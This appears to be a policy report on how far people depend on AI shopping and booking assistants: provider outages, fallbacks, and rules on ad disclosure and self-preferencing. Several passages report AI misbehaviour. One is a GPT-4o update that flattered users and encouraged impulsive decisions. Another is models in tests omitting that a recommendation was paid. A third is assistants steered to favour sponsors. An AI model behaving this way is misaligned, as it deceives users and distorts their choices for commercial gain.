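Shops depend on assistants much less than these numbers suggest. Less than 5% of French shopping sites' traffic comes from assistants, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. Its *AI agents*, an English summary of the same opinion, says this share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. But the forecast comes from companies that answered the authority's consultation, some of which sell assistants or prepare shops for them. The 5% probably understates the influence of assistants, because someone who reads a recommendation in ChatGPT and then types in the shop's address counts as a direct visitor.

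Few people let an AI assistant act without asking them first. In a survey by the consultancy EY, 13% of Canadians said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention, and 10% said they had used an agent to buy something. In what EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* calls pioneer markets, such as India and China, the figure was nearly a quarter. EY advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if they believe customers are adopting it quickly. Its examples of AI acting for people also include riding in a self-driving taxi, which has little to do with shopping.

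Fevad, the trade body for French online retailers, has the opposite interest, since agents could come between its members and their customers. In its survey, cited by the Autorité, 57% of respondents said that wanting to keep full control was an obstacle to letting an agent buy for them, and 46% cited payment security. People who regularly used AI were less reluctant.

Most people also seem to have no second assistant to turn to. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of American chatbot app users regularly used only one, 11% used two and 3% used three or more, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Apptopia sells app data rather than assistants, so it has less at stake in the result. It counted an app as regularly used only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. An earlier Apptopia figure, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, was that one user in five used more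 than one app, but it counted any app a person had opened just once.

The Autorité is more optimistic, and says that consumers and businesses often use several assistants in parallel. One respondent told it that consumers can switch easily and that many use more than one. The authority doesn't name the respondent, but a large provider would have an incentive to tell a competition regulator this. Apptopia's figures are better evidence, though they exclude websites and so wouldn't show that someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Gemini in a browser uses both.

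### What has gone wrong so far

These are some of the main incidents since April 2025:

| Date | What happened | Duration | Who lost what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–29 April 2025 | OpenAI released a flawed update to GPT-4o | About 4 days | ChatGPT users got a flattering, less honest assistant |
| June–July 2025 | Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude | About 6 weeks | Many users of one coding tool lost Claude or had to pay for it separately |
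| 9–10 June 2025 | A server update disconnected OpenAI's machines | 15 h 24 min | At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed |
| 19–20 October 2025 | A DNS fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) | About 14 hours | Many sites and apps failed, including Perplexity |
| 18 November 2025 | An oversized file crashed Cloudflare's software | About 3 hours at its worst, nearly 6 in all | ChatGPT, Claude, X and many other sites failed |
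| 2–3 June 2026 | A faulty configuration at OpenAI | 2 h 15 min | Some users couldn't log in to ChatGPT or use Codex |
| 12 June–1 July 2026 | A US export-control order | 18 full days | Everyone lost Claude Fable 5, and nearly everyone lost Mythos 5 |

OpenAI's June 2025 outage began when a routine daily update restarted the networking software on some of its servers. The restart clashed with another program and deleted the servers' network routes, so they were running but unreachable. OpenAI received alerts immediately but had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly, so it had to reinstall the affected machines. It has since turned off automatic updates on those servers.

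Even at the peak, about two-thirds of ChatGPT requests succeeded, so a user who tried again had a decent chance of getting through. But the fault spread across OpenAI's products. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again*, OpenAI listed 21 affected components of ChatGPT, 14 of its programming interface (API) and 4 of its video generator, Sora.

A year later, a new configuration made one internal service repeatedly open connections, which used up capacity that several products shared. ChatGPT users had trouble logging in, while Codex, the coding agent, told customers that they had sent too many requests. OpenAI (2026) explains that the system for counting requests had failed, and that Codex treated this failure as if customers had reached their limits. Customers who believed the message would have waited or bought more usage, even though they had not caused the problem.

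Smaller incidents are common. Anthropic confirmed a partial outage of several Claude services on 29 September (Schoon, 2026, *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage*). On 1 December, a 55-minute fault affected both ordinary ChatGPT conversations and Dots, OpenAI's agents (IsAIDownNow, 2026, *ChatGPT problems on 1 December 2026*). A user whose Dot had stopped halfway through a task might therefore have had trouble getting help from ChatGPT too.

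**Shared infrastructure.** The AWS fault left an empty DNS record for a database service that many other Amazon services use, so the failure spread well beyond the database. Perplexity's chief executive confirmed that its answer engine was down because of AWS. The shops and booking sites that an assistant needs may also rent servers from AWS, in which case switching to a different assistant would not help.

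Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and screens out attacks and unwanted bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database caused duplicate entries in a file used by Cloudflare's bot detector. The file grew past the detector's size limit, and the software crashed wherever the file arrived. Cloudflare's network distributed a fresh copy every few minutes, so the bad version quickly spread around the world. ChatGPT and Claude come from rival companies and run different models, but people lost access to both because both used Cloudflare.

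In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly by giving more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had released it after good results in automated tests and a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained.

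An outage tracker would have shown nothing during those days, because ChatGPT was answering normally. Users noticed the problem because the flattery was so exaggerated. A flaw like this reaches every user of the model at once, so an update that made the assistant slightly too willing to approve expensive hotels could have changed millions of bookings before anybody saw a pattern.

Windsurf made a coding tool that let programmers use models from several companies. In June 2025, its chief executive said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of its direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf found some capacity elsewhere and asked other users to supply their own Claude accounts.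 Access returned in July, when another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf.

Consumer assistants have the same weakness if they run on a competitor's model. The Autorité reports that Amazon's shopping assistant runs partly on Claude, that Perplexity also offers Claude, and that Apple uses GPT and Gemini. It considers dependence greatest when a company uses a model through the supplier's API, because the supplier controls updates and pricing and the customer can't fix faults. A large customer like Apple can probably negotiate better protection than Windsurf had. For everyone else, there are fewer independent alternatives than there are assistants on the market.

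On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the US and those on its own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

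The order didn't cover Americans, but they lost access too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It restored Mythos to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, and later for customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

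The practical damage was limited because Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order and its other models kept working. Someone asking Claude for a hotel in Lyon could still have used Opus 4.8. An order covering all of a provider's models, or issued a year after release, would have done much more harm. It would also be harder to plan for than a server fault, because the provider's engineers couldn't fix it and nobody would know how long it would last. The Autorité quotes the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which now regards a legally forced withdrawal without notice as a documented business risk.

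When Fable returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, users get a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

### Whether different providers fail together

A second assistant is useful only if it works when the first one doesn't. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* recorded 17 incidents for Claude in the 12 months to August 2026, averaging 49 minutes each and totaling about 14 hours, or about 0.16% of the time. The site relies heavily on user reports, so it probably misses small faults and may count incidents that affected only some people.

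Suppose two providers are each down for 14 hours a year, at unrelated times. The expected overlap is

14 × 14 / 8,760 ≈ 0.022 hours

or about 80 seconds a year. If both providers have outages only during the busiest quarter of the week, when heavy use strains their systems, this rises to between 5 and 6 minutes. The Cloudflare outage alone disrupted ChatGPT and Claude together for around three hours, as much overlap as independent faults would produce in more than 30 years even on the second assumption.

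*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers eight services from three providers. ChatGPT's failures took longer to fix than Claude's but happened less often. Failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic followed weekly and monthly patterns, which makes overlapping failures somewhat more likely than if they were spread evenly. OpenAI was also better at keeping a fault in one service from affecting its others. The data are old, and both companies have since added products and users, so these comparisons may no longer hold.

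A study that counts incidents by day can treat separate outages as simultaneous. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records errors from 09:50 to 11:08 UTC, and the same site's *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records errors from 15:50 to 16:39. These outages were more than four and a half hours apart, so someone with both assistants could have used one or the other all day.

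The opposite mistake is to rely on the official start and end times. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) lists an incident lasting 164 hours and 37 minutes, during which the Claude add-in was missing from Microsoft Office for some people with personal accounts. Anthropic said Claude's main functions were unaffected. ChatGPT had real problems during that time, including 4 hours and 24 minutes of errors on 25 November (IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026)). A program comparing only the logged times would wrongly conclude that both assistants had failed together for over four hours.

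Another overlap occurred on 30 November, when ChatGPT's errors began three minutes before the tracker closed the Claude incident. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 30, 2026* (2026) lists the missing add-in among the other services with incidents at the time, but warns that overlapping incidents aren't necessarily related.

Trackers can also report different lengths for the same incident. Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4260* (2026) lists the June 2026 outage as 6 hours and 11 minutes long, but by OpenAI's account it lasted about two and a quarter hours. The tracker probably kept counting until OpenAI marked the incident as resolved, hours after the service had recovered. A better study would send the same simple request to each assistant every minute and record which ones answered.

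Outages that happen close together don't necessarily share a cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked.

One provider's outage might still cause outages at others if many users switch to them. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had problems on the same morning, and some journalists suspected that ChatGPT's users had overloaded the other two. Nobody confirmed this, but it is plausible. Going by the May 2026 figures, if a quarter of ChatGPT's monthly users tried Claude instead, they would more than double its usual number of users. Claude might then be slow or unavailable for people who needed a substitute.

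Providers' own faults seem to coincide rarely, but a fault in infrastructure they share can stop several at once. Infrastructure is also the hardest part for users to check. In its survey of cloud platforms, the Autorité found Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's, and GPT-5 on Amazon's and Microsoft's. Business customers can therefore choose between cloud platforms for each model, but customers of two different models may depend on the same cloud company.

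### Fallbacks and what they cost

Different fallbacks protect against different failures:

| What fails | Second provider | Model on the user's own computer | Going directly to the hotel or shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The provider's own systems | Helps | Helps with simple tasks | Helps |
| Shared infrastructure | Helps only if it uses different infrastructure | Works, but may not reach the web | Helps if the site is still up, or by phone |
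| A bad update | Helps if the user notices the problem | Helps, as the model changes only when the user updates it | Helps if the user notices |
| A supplier's cut-off | Helps if it uses another supplier | Helps | Helps |
| A government order | Helps unless the order covers it too | Usually helps if the user has already downloaded it | Helps |

A backup subscription with a second provider, at $20 a month, costs $240 a year. If the main assistant is down for 14 hours that year, the user pays about $17 for each hour of cover. That is too much for most people who can wait a few hours to book a hotel. A free account is a better backup for occasional use. It may be slower and show ads, but it costs nothing to keep.

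Preparing a backup assistant is the greater burden. A new assistant has no record of the user's preferences and can't act until the user has connected email, calendars and a payment card. Doing this in advance gives a second company access to sensitive data and creates another account that someone could break into. Claude and Gemini offer tools for importing user information from another assistant, but the Autorité points out that these are designed for people who are switching permanently. They don't keep two assistants in sync. Rules on portability might make preparation less burdensome, but they can't make people set up a backup before they need one.

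Companies can switch between models automatically. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), an analysis of 156 severe incidents in systems that run language models, recommends intelligent failover, in which software redirects requests when a system fails. Because companies usually pay for API use by the amount of text, a standby model costs little until they need it, but testing it costs more. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and the mock-shop experiments found that models favour different products and positions. A travel site that switched from GPT to Claude during an outage might keep taking bookings but send many of its customers to different hotels.

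Companies that use several models need to know which suppliers those models have in common. The Autorité mentions Veolia, a French water and waste company, which reportedly uses almost every foundation model on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. Veolia could cope well if Anthropic withdrew Claude or raised its price, but a Bedrock failure could cut off all those models at once.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no provider can then switch off or update that copy without the owner's consent. In November, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. At four bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, and the computer needs slightly more free memory than that to run it at a reasonable speed. Most phones and many cheaper laptops don't have that much.

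The owner also gives up some quality. In the largest of the mock shops built to steer agents, an older Qwen model of the same size hardly ever bought the right product. A local model may therefore work well for drafting an email during an outage but poorly for choosing between 2,000 products. It still needs a search service to find current hotel prices, so it doesn't remove every outside dependency. It also keeps whatever restrictions the developer trained into it, as DeepSeek's R1 did when people ran it themselves.

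As a compromise between running a model on a laptop and using a supplier's API, a business can run an open-weight model on a cloud platform. The Autorité found gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on all five cloud platforms it compared. A company could move it between clouds with almost no change in its behaviour, although the model would be weaker than the best commercial ones.

Users can still book on the hotel's own website or by phone when the assistant is unavailable, though this takes longer. They need to know which hotel to contact and be able to log in. The simplest precaution is to keep passwords, booking references and confirmation emails somewhere outside the assistant. Otherwise, a traveller who needs to change a reservation from the airport may be stuck until the assistant recovers.

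Hotels and shops also have to keep their ordinary websites and phone lines open. Assistants supply less than 5% of shopping traffic, so a typical French shop loses few visits during an outage. If that share were 25%, a day without a major assistant would be noticeable, and some of the affected customers would use the shop's website or phone instead. A hotel that had closed its phone line because agents handled most of its bookings would lose the customers who tried to call.

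An agent that fails halfway through a purchase creates a problem that none of these fallbacks solves by itself. Suppose it sends the payment for a hotel room and stops before it receives the confirmation. The user may pay for two rooms if they book again with another assistant, or have no room if they do nothing. Payment systems can prevent some duplicates by giving each purchase a unique reference and ignoring a second request with the same one. This works only if the retry uses the original reference, which another assistant or a person booking by phone wouldn't have. The user should check with the hotel or the bank before trying again.

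## Disclosure and neutrality duties

A law against steering can impose a disclosure duty, which lets an assistant favour a seller as long as the user is told, or a neutrality duty, which stops it from favouring anyone for its provider's gain. Regulators have already tried both on older intermediaries.

### The bias in airline reservation screens

In the early 1980s, most US travel agents booked flights on a computer terminal supplied by an airline. American Airlines' system, Sabre, served 43% of agencies by revenue and United's, Apollo, served 27%, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985). Each system also listed competitors' flights, because agents would have had little use for it otherwise, but its owner ranked those flights in its own favor.

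In the court's hypothetical example, a customer wants to leave Denver for New York at around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. If United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, it treats Frontier's as a 12:30 departure and lists United's first. The screen still shows the true times, so nothing on it is false. But it has room for only eight flights, and a few such penalties can push a better flight onto the next screen, which the travel agent sees only after pressing a button.

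The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the airline regulator, banned biased displays in reservation systems from November 1984. Rezendes (1988), in *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry*, told Congress that, by the owners' analyses, these systems raised their airline revenue by 9% to 24% before the ban and by 9% to 15% after it. The Department of Transportation's estimate for the period after the ban was higher, at 12% to 40%.

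These estimates are rough, and airlines had reasons to dispute them. In *Airline Competition* (1986), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, United put its profit from the extra sales at about $42 million up to 1984 and nothing after that. Consultants working for 11 rival airlines expected more than $500 million each for Apollo and Sabre by 1990. The auditors thought the evidence was too weak to choose between the two estimates. But even the owners' analyses implied that much of the gain remained after the ban.

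Some of what survived came from a "halo effect", in which agents favoured the airline they dealt with every day. Owners also gave agents more reliable information about the last seats on their own flights, and could print boarding passes for them. An assistant's provider could gain in the same way without changing the assistant's ranking. If an assistant gets live prices from its provider's own hotel service but has to read a rival's website through a browser, it may recommend the provider's service because the data are better. The user gets a dependable booking, but the provider has influenced the choice by deciding how good each connection would be.

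The owners also made money from booking fees. The 1984 rules required them to charge all airlines the same fees, so they set uniform fees that were several times what some competitors had paid before. By 1986, Sabre and Apollo charged about double what a booking cost them. Airlines could hardly refuse to pay. Continental stopped paying fees to one of the smaller systems in 1984 but gave in after six weeks because it was losing so many sales.

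The US rules on computer reservations systems ended in 2004. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* explain that by then US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. The department kept the ban on biased displays for six more months because it thought bias might return if the ban ended at once. An independent system has no flights of its own to favour, but it can sell airlines better positions in its displays. The same would be true of an assistant whose provider owned no hotels or booking sites.

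The Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) moved the US from a neutrality duty to a weaker disclosure duty for flight search, banning only undisclosed bias. A flight-search site may now favour certain airlines if it puts a notice at the top of each page of results stating that the flights are not in neutral order.

### Google Shopping and its remedy

From 2008, Google showed its own price-comparison results, with pictures, in a box at or near the top of the search page, while its algorithms demoted competing comparison sites. The European Commission found that even the best-placed competitor appeared, on average, on the fourth page. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024.

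The court accepted that a dominant company may sometimes treat its own products better than its rivals', and looked at the circumstances of the case. Google supplied a great deal of the comparison sites' traffic, users mostly clicked on the first few results, and the sites couldn't realistically replace the visits they lost.

A shop that sued an assistant's provider today might fail on the last point, because assistants still send shops few of their visitors. Competition law might therefore protect shops only after they have come to depend on assistants.

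Google's remedy was to auction places in the shopping box. Since 2017, competing comparison services have been able to bid against Google's own service, and hundreds have taken part. But a 2020 analysis by a lawyer for Google's competitors found that less than 1% of the traffic from the box reached a competing comparison site. The lawyer's clients wanted a tougher remedy, so the figure should be treated with some caution, but it is consistent with the box's design, which sends most clicks straight to shops.

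An auction is also an imperfect form of equal treatment. Google's shopping service pays its bids to Google itself, while a competitor's bid is a real cost. Competitors may have to give up much of their profit on each sale to appear at all. If an assistant's provider auctioned the first recommendation for "hotels in Lyon", any hotel could bid, but the ranking could still favour the one with the most to spend.

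The conduct in the case began nine years before the decision, and the final judgment came seven years after it. By the time a court ruled on how ChatGPT ranked hotels this winter, several newer models would have replaced the one that produced the rankings.

### Which current rules reach an assistant

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services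 Act*.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says it covers retrieval but not conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the decision as not separating the two functions, but agree that the duties apply to search. They argue that the chat function might still fall within OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system". Users can hardly see the boundary, since ChatGPT might search the web for one question about hotels and answer the next from memory.

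The category also affects disclosure duties. Article 26 of the DSA requires every ad to show that it is an ad, who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. Article 27 requires services to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Both articles are addressed to "online platforms", which the DSA treats separately from search engines. If the Commission had called ChatGPT a platform, they would have applied more clearly, but Stan points out that OpenAI would also have gained a safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for companies that host other people's content.

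Other duties clearly apply to a very large search engine. OpenAI, which announced ads for European users a few weeks before the designation, will have to publish an archive of its ads that includes the main criteria advertisers used to target people. The audit of ChatGPT's American ads couldn't establish why poorer accounts saw more of them, and an archive could help answer that question in Europe.

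The most useful change may be access to data. Under Article 40, approved researchers can ask for internal data to study "systemic risks", which include risks to consumer protection and media pluralism. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI could obtain the records that outside auditors have lacked. Researchers would have to show they were studying a risk to society, so one hotel's complaint wouldn't be enough.

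**Self-preferencing.** The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) bans the largest digital companies, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. Unlike in the Google Shopping case, the European Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm first. The ban covers only services the Commission has designated, including Google Search. In March 2025, the Commission took the preliminary view that Google still favoured its own shopping, hotel and transport results.

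The DMA's definition of ranking suits assistants unusually well because it applies even if a service presents only one result. The law also has a category for "virtual assistants", software that handles requests and gives access to other services, which sounds very much like an agent. But generative AI isn't a separate category, and a company has no duties until the Commission designates its service. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that designating ChatGPT as a search engine under the DMA is no longer far-fetched, though ChatGPT would face a harder test than the one it has just passed.

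EU consumer law requires companies to disclose clearly when somebody has paid for the ranking of the results they show in response to a consumer's search query. A higher commission in return for a better position counts as payment. The rule has no size threshold, so it should cover a small travel assistant as well as ChatGPT. It is less certain that one hotel recommended in a paragraph of advice counts as a "search result". The rule doesn't cover a provider that favours its own booking service, because nobody pays for the ranking.

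In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a general ban on deceptive practices. Its staff told search engines in 2013 that paid results needed clear labels, and that a voice service should read the disclosure aloud. In 2020 the FTC settled with LendEDU, a loan-comparison site that had sold places in rankings it described as objective. As of May 2026, OpenAI promised that ads did not influence ChatGPT's answers, Anthropic promised that advertisers did not influence Claude's, and Perplexity promised that advertisers could not pay to appear in its product listings. The LendEDU settlement suggests that the FTC would have a much easier case against a provider that secretly broke such a promise than against one that had promised nothing.

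US airline law is more specific, but it may not cover an assistant. The version of the rule in the eCFR's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) applies to airlines and ticket agents that operate flight-search systems, and a company that only recommends flights may not be a ticket agent. The rule also concerns displays with more than one airline's flights, so it might not cover an agent that proposes a single flight.

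The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which published a paper on AI agents in March 2026, treats existing consumer law as applying to them. A 2025 designation also gives the CMA special powers over Google's search service, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not over the Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the CMA consulted on requiring Google to rank search results fairly and give businesses an effective way to complain. If that requirement is adopted and Gemini remains excluded, Google would have to rank hotels fairly in AI Mode but not in Gemini.

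The EU is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could add rules on manipulative design and on AI agents. The Commission planned to propose it in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties yet.

The next table applies these rules to the Lyon booking.

| What the provider does | EU | US |
| --- | --- | --- |
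| Shows a hotel's ad below the answer | Must identify it as an ad | Must identify it as an ad |
| Ranks a hotel higher for extra commission | Must disclose the payment, if the answer counts as search results | Probably must disclose it |
| Puts its own booking service first | Banned for designated gatekeeper services, otherwise only in some cases of dominance | No general ban outside antitrust law |
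| Tells the model to describe other hotels coolly | Only the general ban on misleading consumers | Only the general ban on deception |
| Searches one partner's booking site and no others | No specific rule unless the partner paid for ranking, or the provider owns it and is a gatekeeper | No specific rule |

### Steering that a label can't mark

The rules are clearest for ads and weakest for the last two rows of the table. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* sorts commercial influence into four levels, which become harder to detect as they move away from the visible text. At the first level, the assistant names a product. At the second, it frames the question. For example, it might tell a tired user about vitamin deficiencies instead of sleep because a supplement company is paying. At the third, it directs the user or itself towards a particular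 next step, such as using one booking site. At the fourth, it changes the user's preferences over many conversations.

A "Sponsored" label can mark a brand of vitamins, but the sentence about deficiencies may be true, name no product and look like ordinary advice. If the answer leaves out sleep, there is nothing on the screen to label. The labels in the bookshop experiment also marked only the sponsored titles, not the faint criticism of other books.

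The paper defines influence by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If x is a hotel, u the user's preferences, c the request and π the commercial arrangement, the influence is

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends the hotel with the arrangement in force, and the second is the probability without it. "Do" means that someone switches the arrangement on or off, rather than comparing cases where it happened to be on or off. If the hotel's chance of being recommended is 40% with the arrangement and 20% without it, the influence is 20 percentage points.

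Suppose a hotel sells rooms only through booking site A, and the assistant recommends the hotel in half of its searches there. The assistant uses A for 40% of requests, so the hotel's chance of being recommended is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The provider then signs a deal with A and raises A's share of requests to 80%, which doubles the hotel's chance to 40%. A's ranking hasn't changed, and neither has the way the assistant picks among A's results, so an honest label on either ranking would show nothing unusual.

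A search engine that favours its own services usually still lists competitors somewhere on the page, but an agent that never calls a booking site shows none of its rooms. Hotels that sell only through that site don't appear at all, which is worse for them than being ranked lower. The paper calls this "total foreclosure". A provider could disclose it in a sentence, such as "I searched only A, which pays us", but that wouldn't tell the user that other sites had better rooms.

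The comparison also needs a baseline, and there may not be an obvious one. Language models give different answers to the same question, and small changes in wording can change the answer. A model might also favor famous hotel chains without any payment because they appear often in its training data, and removing a commercial deal would not remove that preference. The baseline is therefore the same assistant without the deal, though that assistant may still be biased. Comparing the two is enough to measure the deal's effect on recommendations, but only the provider can easily run the test.

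The right response also depends on who caused the bias. The paper suggests disclosure when a seller has paid the provider, competition law when the provider favours itself, and better security when a seller has manipulated the assistant without the provider's help. Any of these causes can make the assistant list the same hotel first, so a regulator who sees only the answer can't tell which response is right.

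### An ad label for MCP

One gap may be easier to close, which is that a model can leave out the label on an ad it receives through MCP. Pouryousef and colleagues propose putting the label in separate data fields that the user's app can show directly. For a hotel in Lyon, the fields might contain:

| Field | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Sponsored | Yes |
| Advertiser | The hotel's owner |
| Why this ad was selected | The user asked for a central hotel in Lyon |
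| Commercial relationship | The booking site earns a commission on each stay |
| Where the link leads | The hotel's own booking page |

The server would send these fields with each paid item. The app would then show a marker beside the hotel's name, even if the model praised the hotel without mentioning the payment. This is a significant improvement on relying on the model to disclose the payment, which models in the flight tests often failed to do. A travel site legally required to show a notice would be unwise to rely on a model to write it.

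Pouryousef and colleagues want the fields to be part of MCP itself because no smaller group of companies controls the ads. They found 173 advertising networks aimed at agents, but only 10 server descriptions mentioned one. On about half of the servers that returned ads, the operators had inserted the ads themselves, and a standard that only the networks adopted would miss most of these. Ordinary ad blockers wouldn't solve the problem either, because a widely used blocklist recognised only 4.5% of the ad links.

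Existing practice offers some support for the design. Ads with information in separate fields disclosed an average of 3 of the 5 elements checked, compared with 1.17 for ads with markers in the text. Part of this difference is automatic, because a separate field counts as two of the elements, a label and separation from the unpaid results. Operators who add fields may also be more open to begin with.

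The main weakness is that servers would label their own ads. MCP already lets servers describe their tools in optional annotations, but under its specification, apps should not trust these annotations. Shopping agents in the ACES tests were also less likely to choose a product tagged "Sponsored", so a server that labeled its ads would lose sales to one that didn't.

Many links contain a code that shows who earns the commission, so apps could catch some of the cheating by comparing these codes with the declared fields. This would fail for links that first go through the operator's own site, which made up 41% of the total. The directories that list MCP servers could open a sample of these links and remove operators whose labels were false.

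The label could also become meaningless through overuse. A travel server that earns a commission on every hotel would have to mark all of them, and the user would learn nothing about why one came first. Disclosing whether the commission differed between the hotels or affected their order would be more useful. The proposal's field for the commercial relationship could hold this information, but an operator could enter only "affiliate partner" and reveal very little.

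The label would cover only what a tool returns. It couldn't show that the provider had told the model to favour a sponsor, or that the agent had called one booking site and ignored five others. An app could list the tools the agent called, which would at least show the user where it hadn't looked.

### Whether a ranking can be neutral

The standard objection to a ban on favouritism, which looks attractive if labels miss so much, is that no ranking is neutral. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, argued in 2010 that search engines exist to discriminate between websites, and that a rule against doing so would make no sense. Someone who asks for a quiet hotel wants the assistant to rank noisy ones lower. The assistant must also weigh a ten-minute walk against an extra €15, and any weighting will help some hotels and hurt others.

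This is a good argument against asking an official to define the correct ranking. It is a much weaker one against a narrower rule, which lets providers choose their criteria but bans them from ranking for their own gain. Suppose an assistant scores each hotel as

score = fit with the request + λ × commission

The provider may define "fit" however it likes, but λ has to be zero. The American airline rule works roughly this way. It doesn't dictate whether a cheap flight should rank above a fast one. A site that lets an airline's identity affect the order must disclose this, and it must still display the flights that best match the user's criteria at least as prominently as any others.

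A provider could test compliance with this rule by running the assistant on a thousand requests with two similar hotels, randomly choosing each time which one pays the higher commission. If commission has no effect, the better-paying hotel should come first about half the time, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A result of 60% would be strong evidence of a breach. The provider doesn't have to judge which hotel is better, because each one pays the higher commission in about half the requests.

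The test can miss bias that the model acquired in training. If the provider trained its model on which recommendations had earned the most money, the model might have learned to favor certain chains, and it would then recommend them whatever commission appeared in the test. To detect this, the provider would have to compare the model with one trained without the revenue data, which is far more expensive than running the test. A regulator could more easily ban the use of revenue data in training and inspect the records.

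A criterion that looks fair but also benefits the provider is a harder problem. Airlines faced this soon after the 1984 ban. Reservation systems could favor connections on a single airline, which benefited large airlines with many connecting flights, including the systems' owners. But passengers also had reasons to prefer these connections, since changing airlines can mean a longer walk and lost luggage. The Federal Register (1997) describes a later dispute over how Apollo displayed flights that made a stop without a change of plane. Apollo's new display order allegedly helped United, one of the main owners of the company that ran Apollo.

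A similar dispute could arise over assistants. OpenAI might rank hotels higher if they accept ChatGPT Wallet, because the booking is quicker and less likely to fail. This would benefit both users and OpenAI. A fair criterion would reward any hotel with an equally quick and reliable checkout, whichever company's wallet it used. If OpenAI favored only hotels that accept its own wallet, it would have to explain how this helped users.

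The narrower rule, a ban on ranking for gain, still lets the assistant recommend the same hotel to everyone, as long as it does so because the hotel suits them. This differs from a duty to give every seller the same exposure, which never worked in de Cornière and Taylor's model.

A duty covering paid placement would not address other distortions. An agent that picks whichever option is listed first, or a brand familiar from its training data, may earn its provider nothing extra by doing so. These are product defects that the provider has a commercial reason to fix. When a hotel pays for a better position, the provider has a commercial reason to keep the distortion, so a legal duty adds the most in that case.

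## Rules on access, defaults and switching

Under a neutrality duty, a regulator has to keep checking how an assistant ranks hotels. Another approach is to make steering less profitable by letting users leave easily.

For switching to work, rival assistants have to be able to reach users, usually through a phone, browser or messaging app that another company owns. They also need access to shops and booking sites, some of which would rather keep agents out. And users have to be able to transfer the preferences and history that their old assistant has stored.

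### WhatsApp and Android

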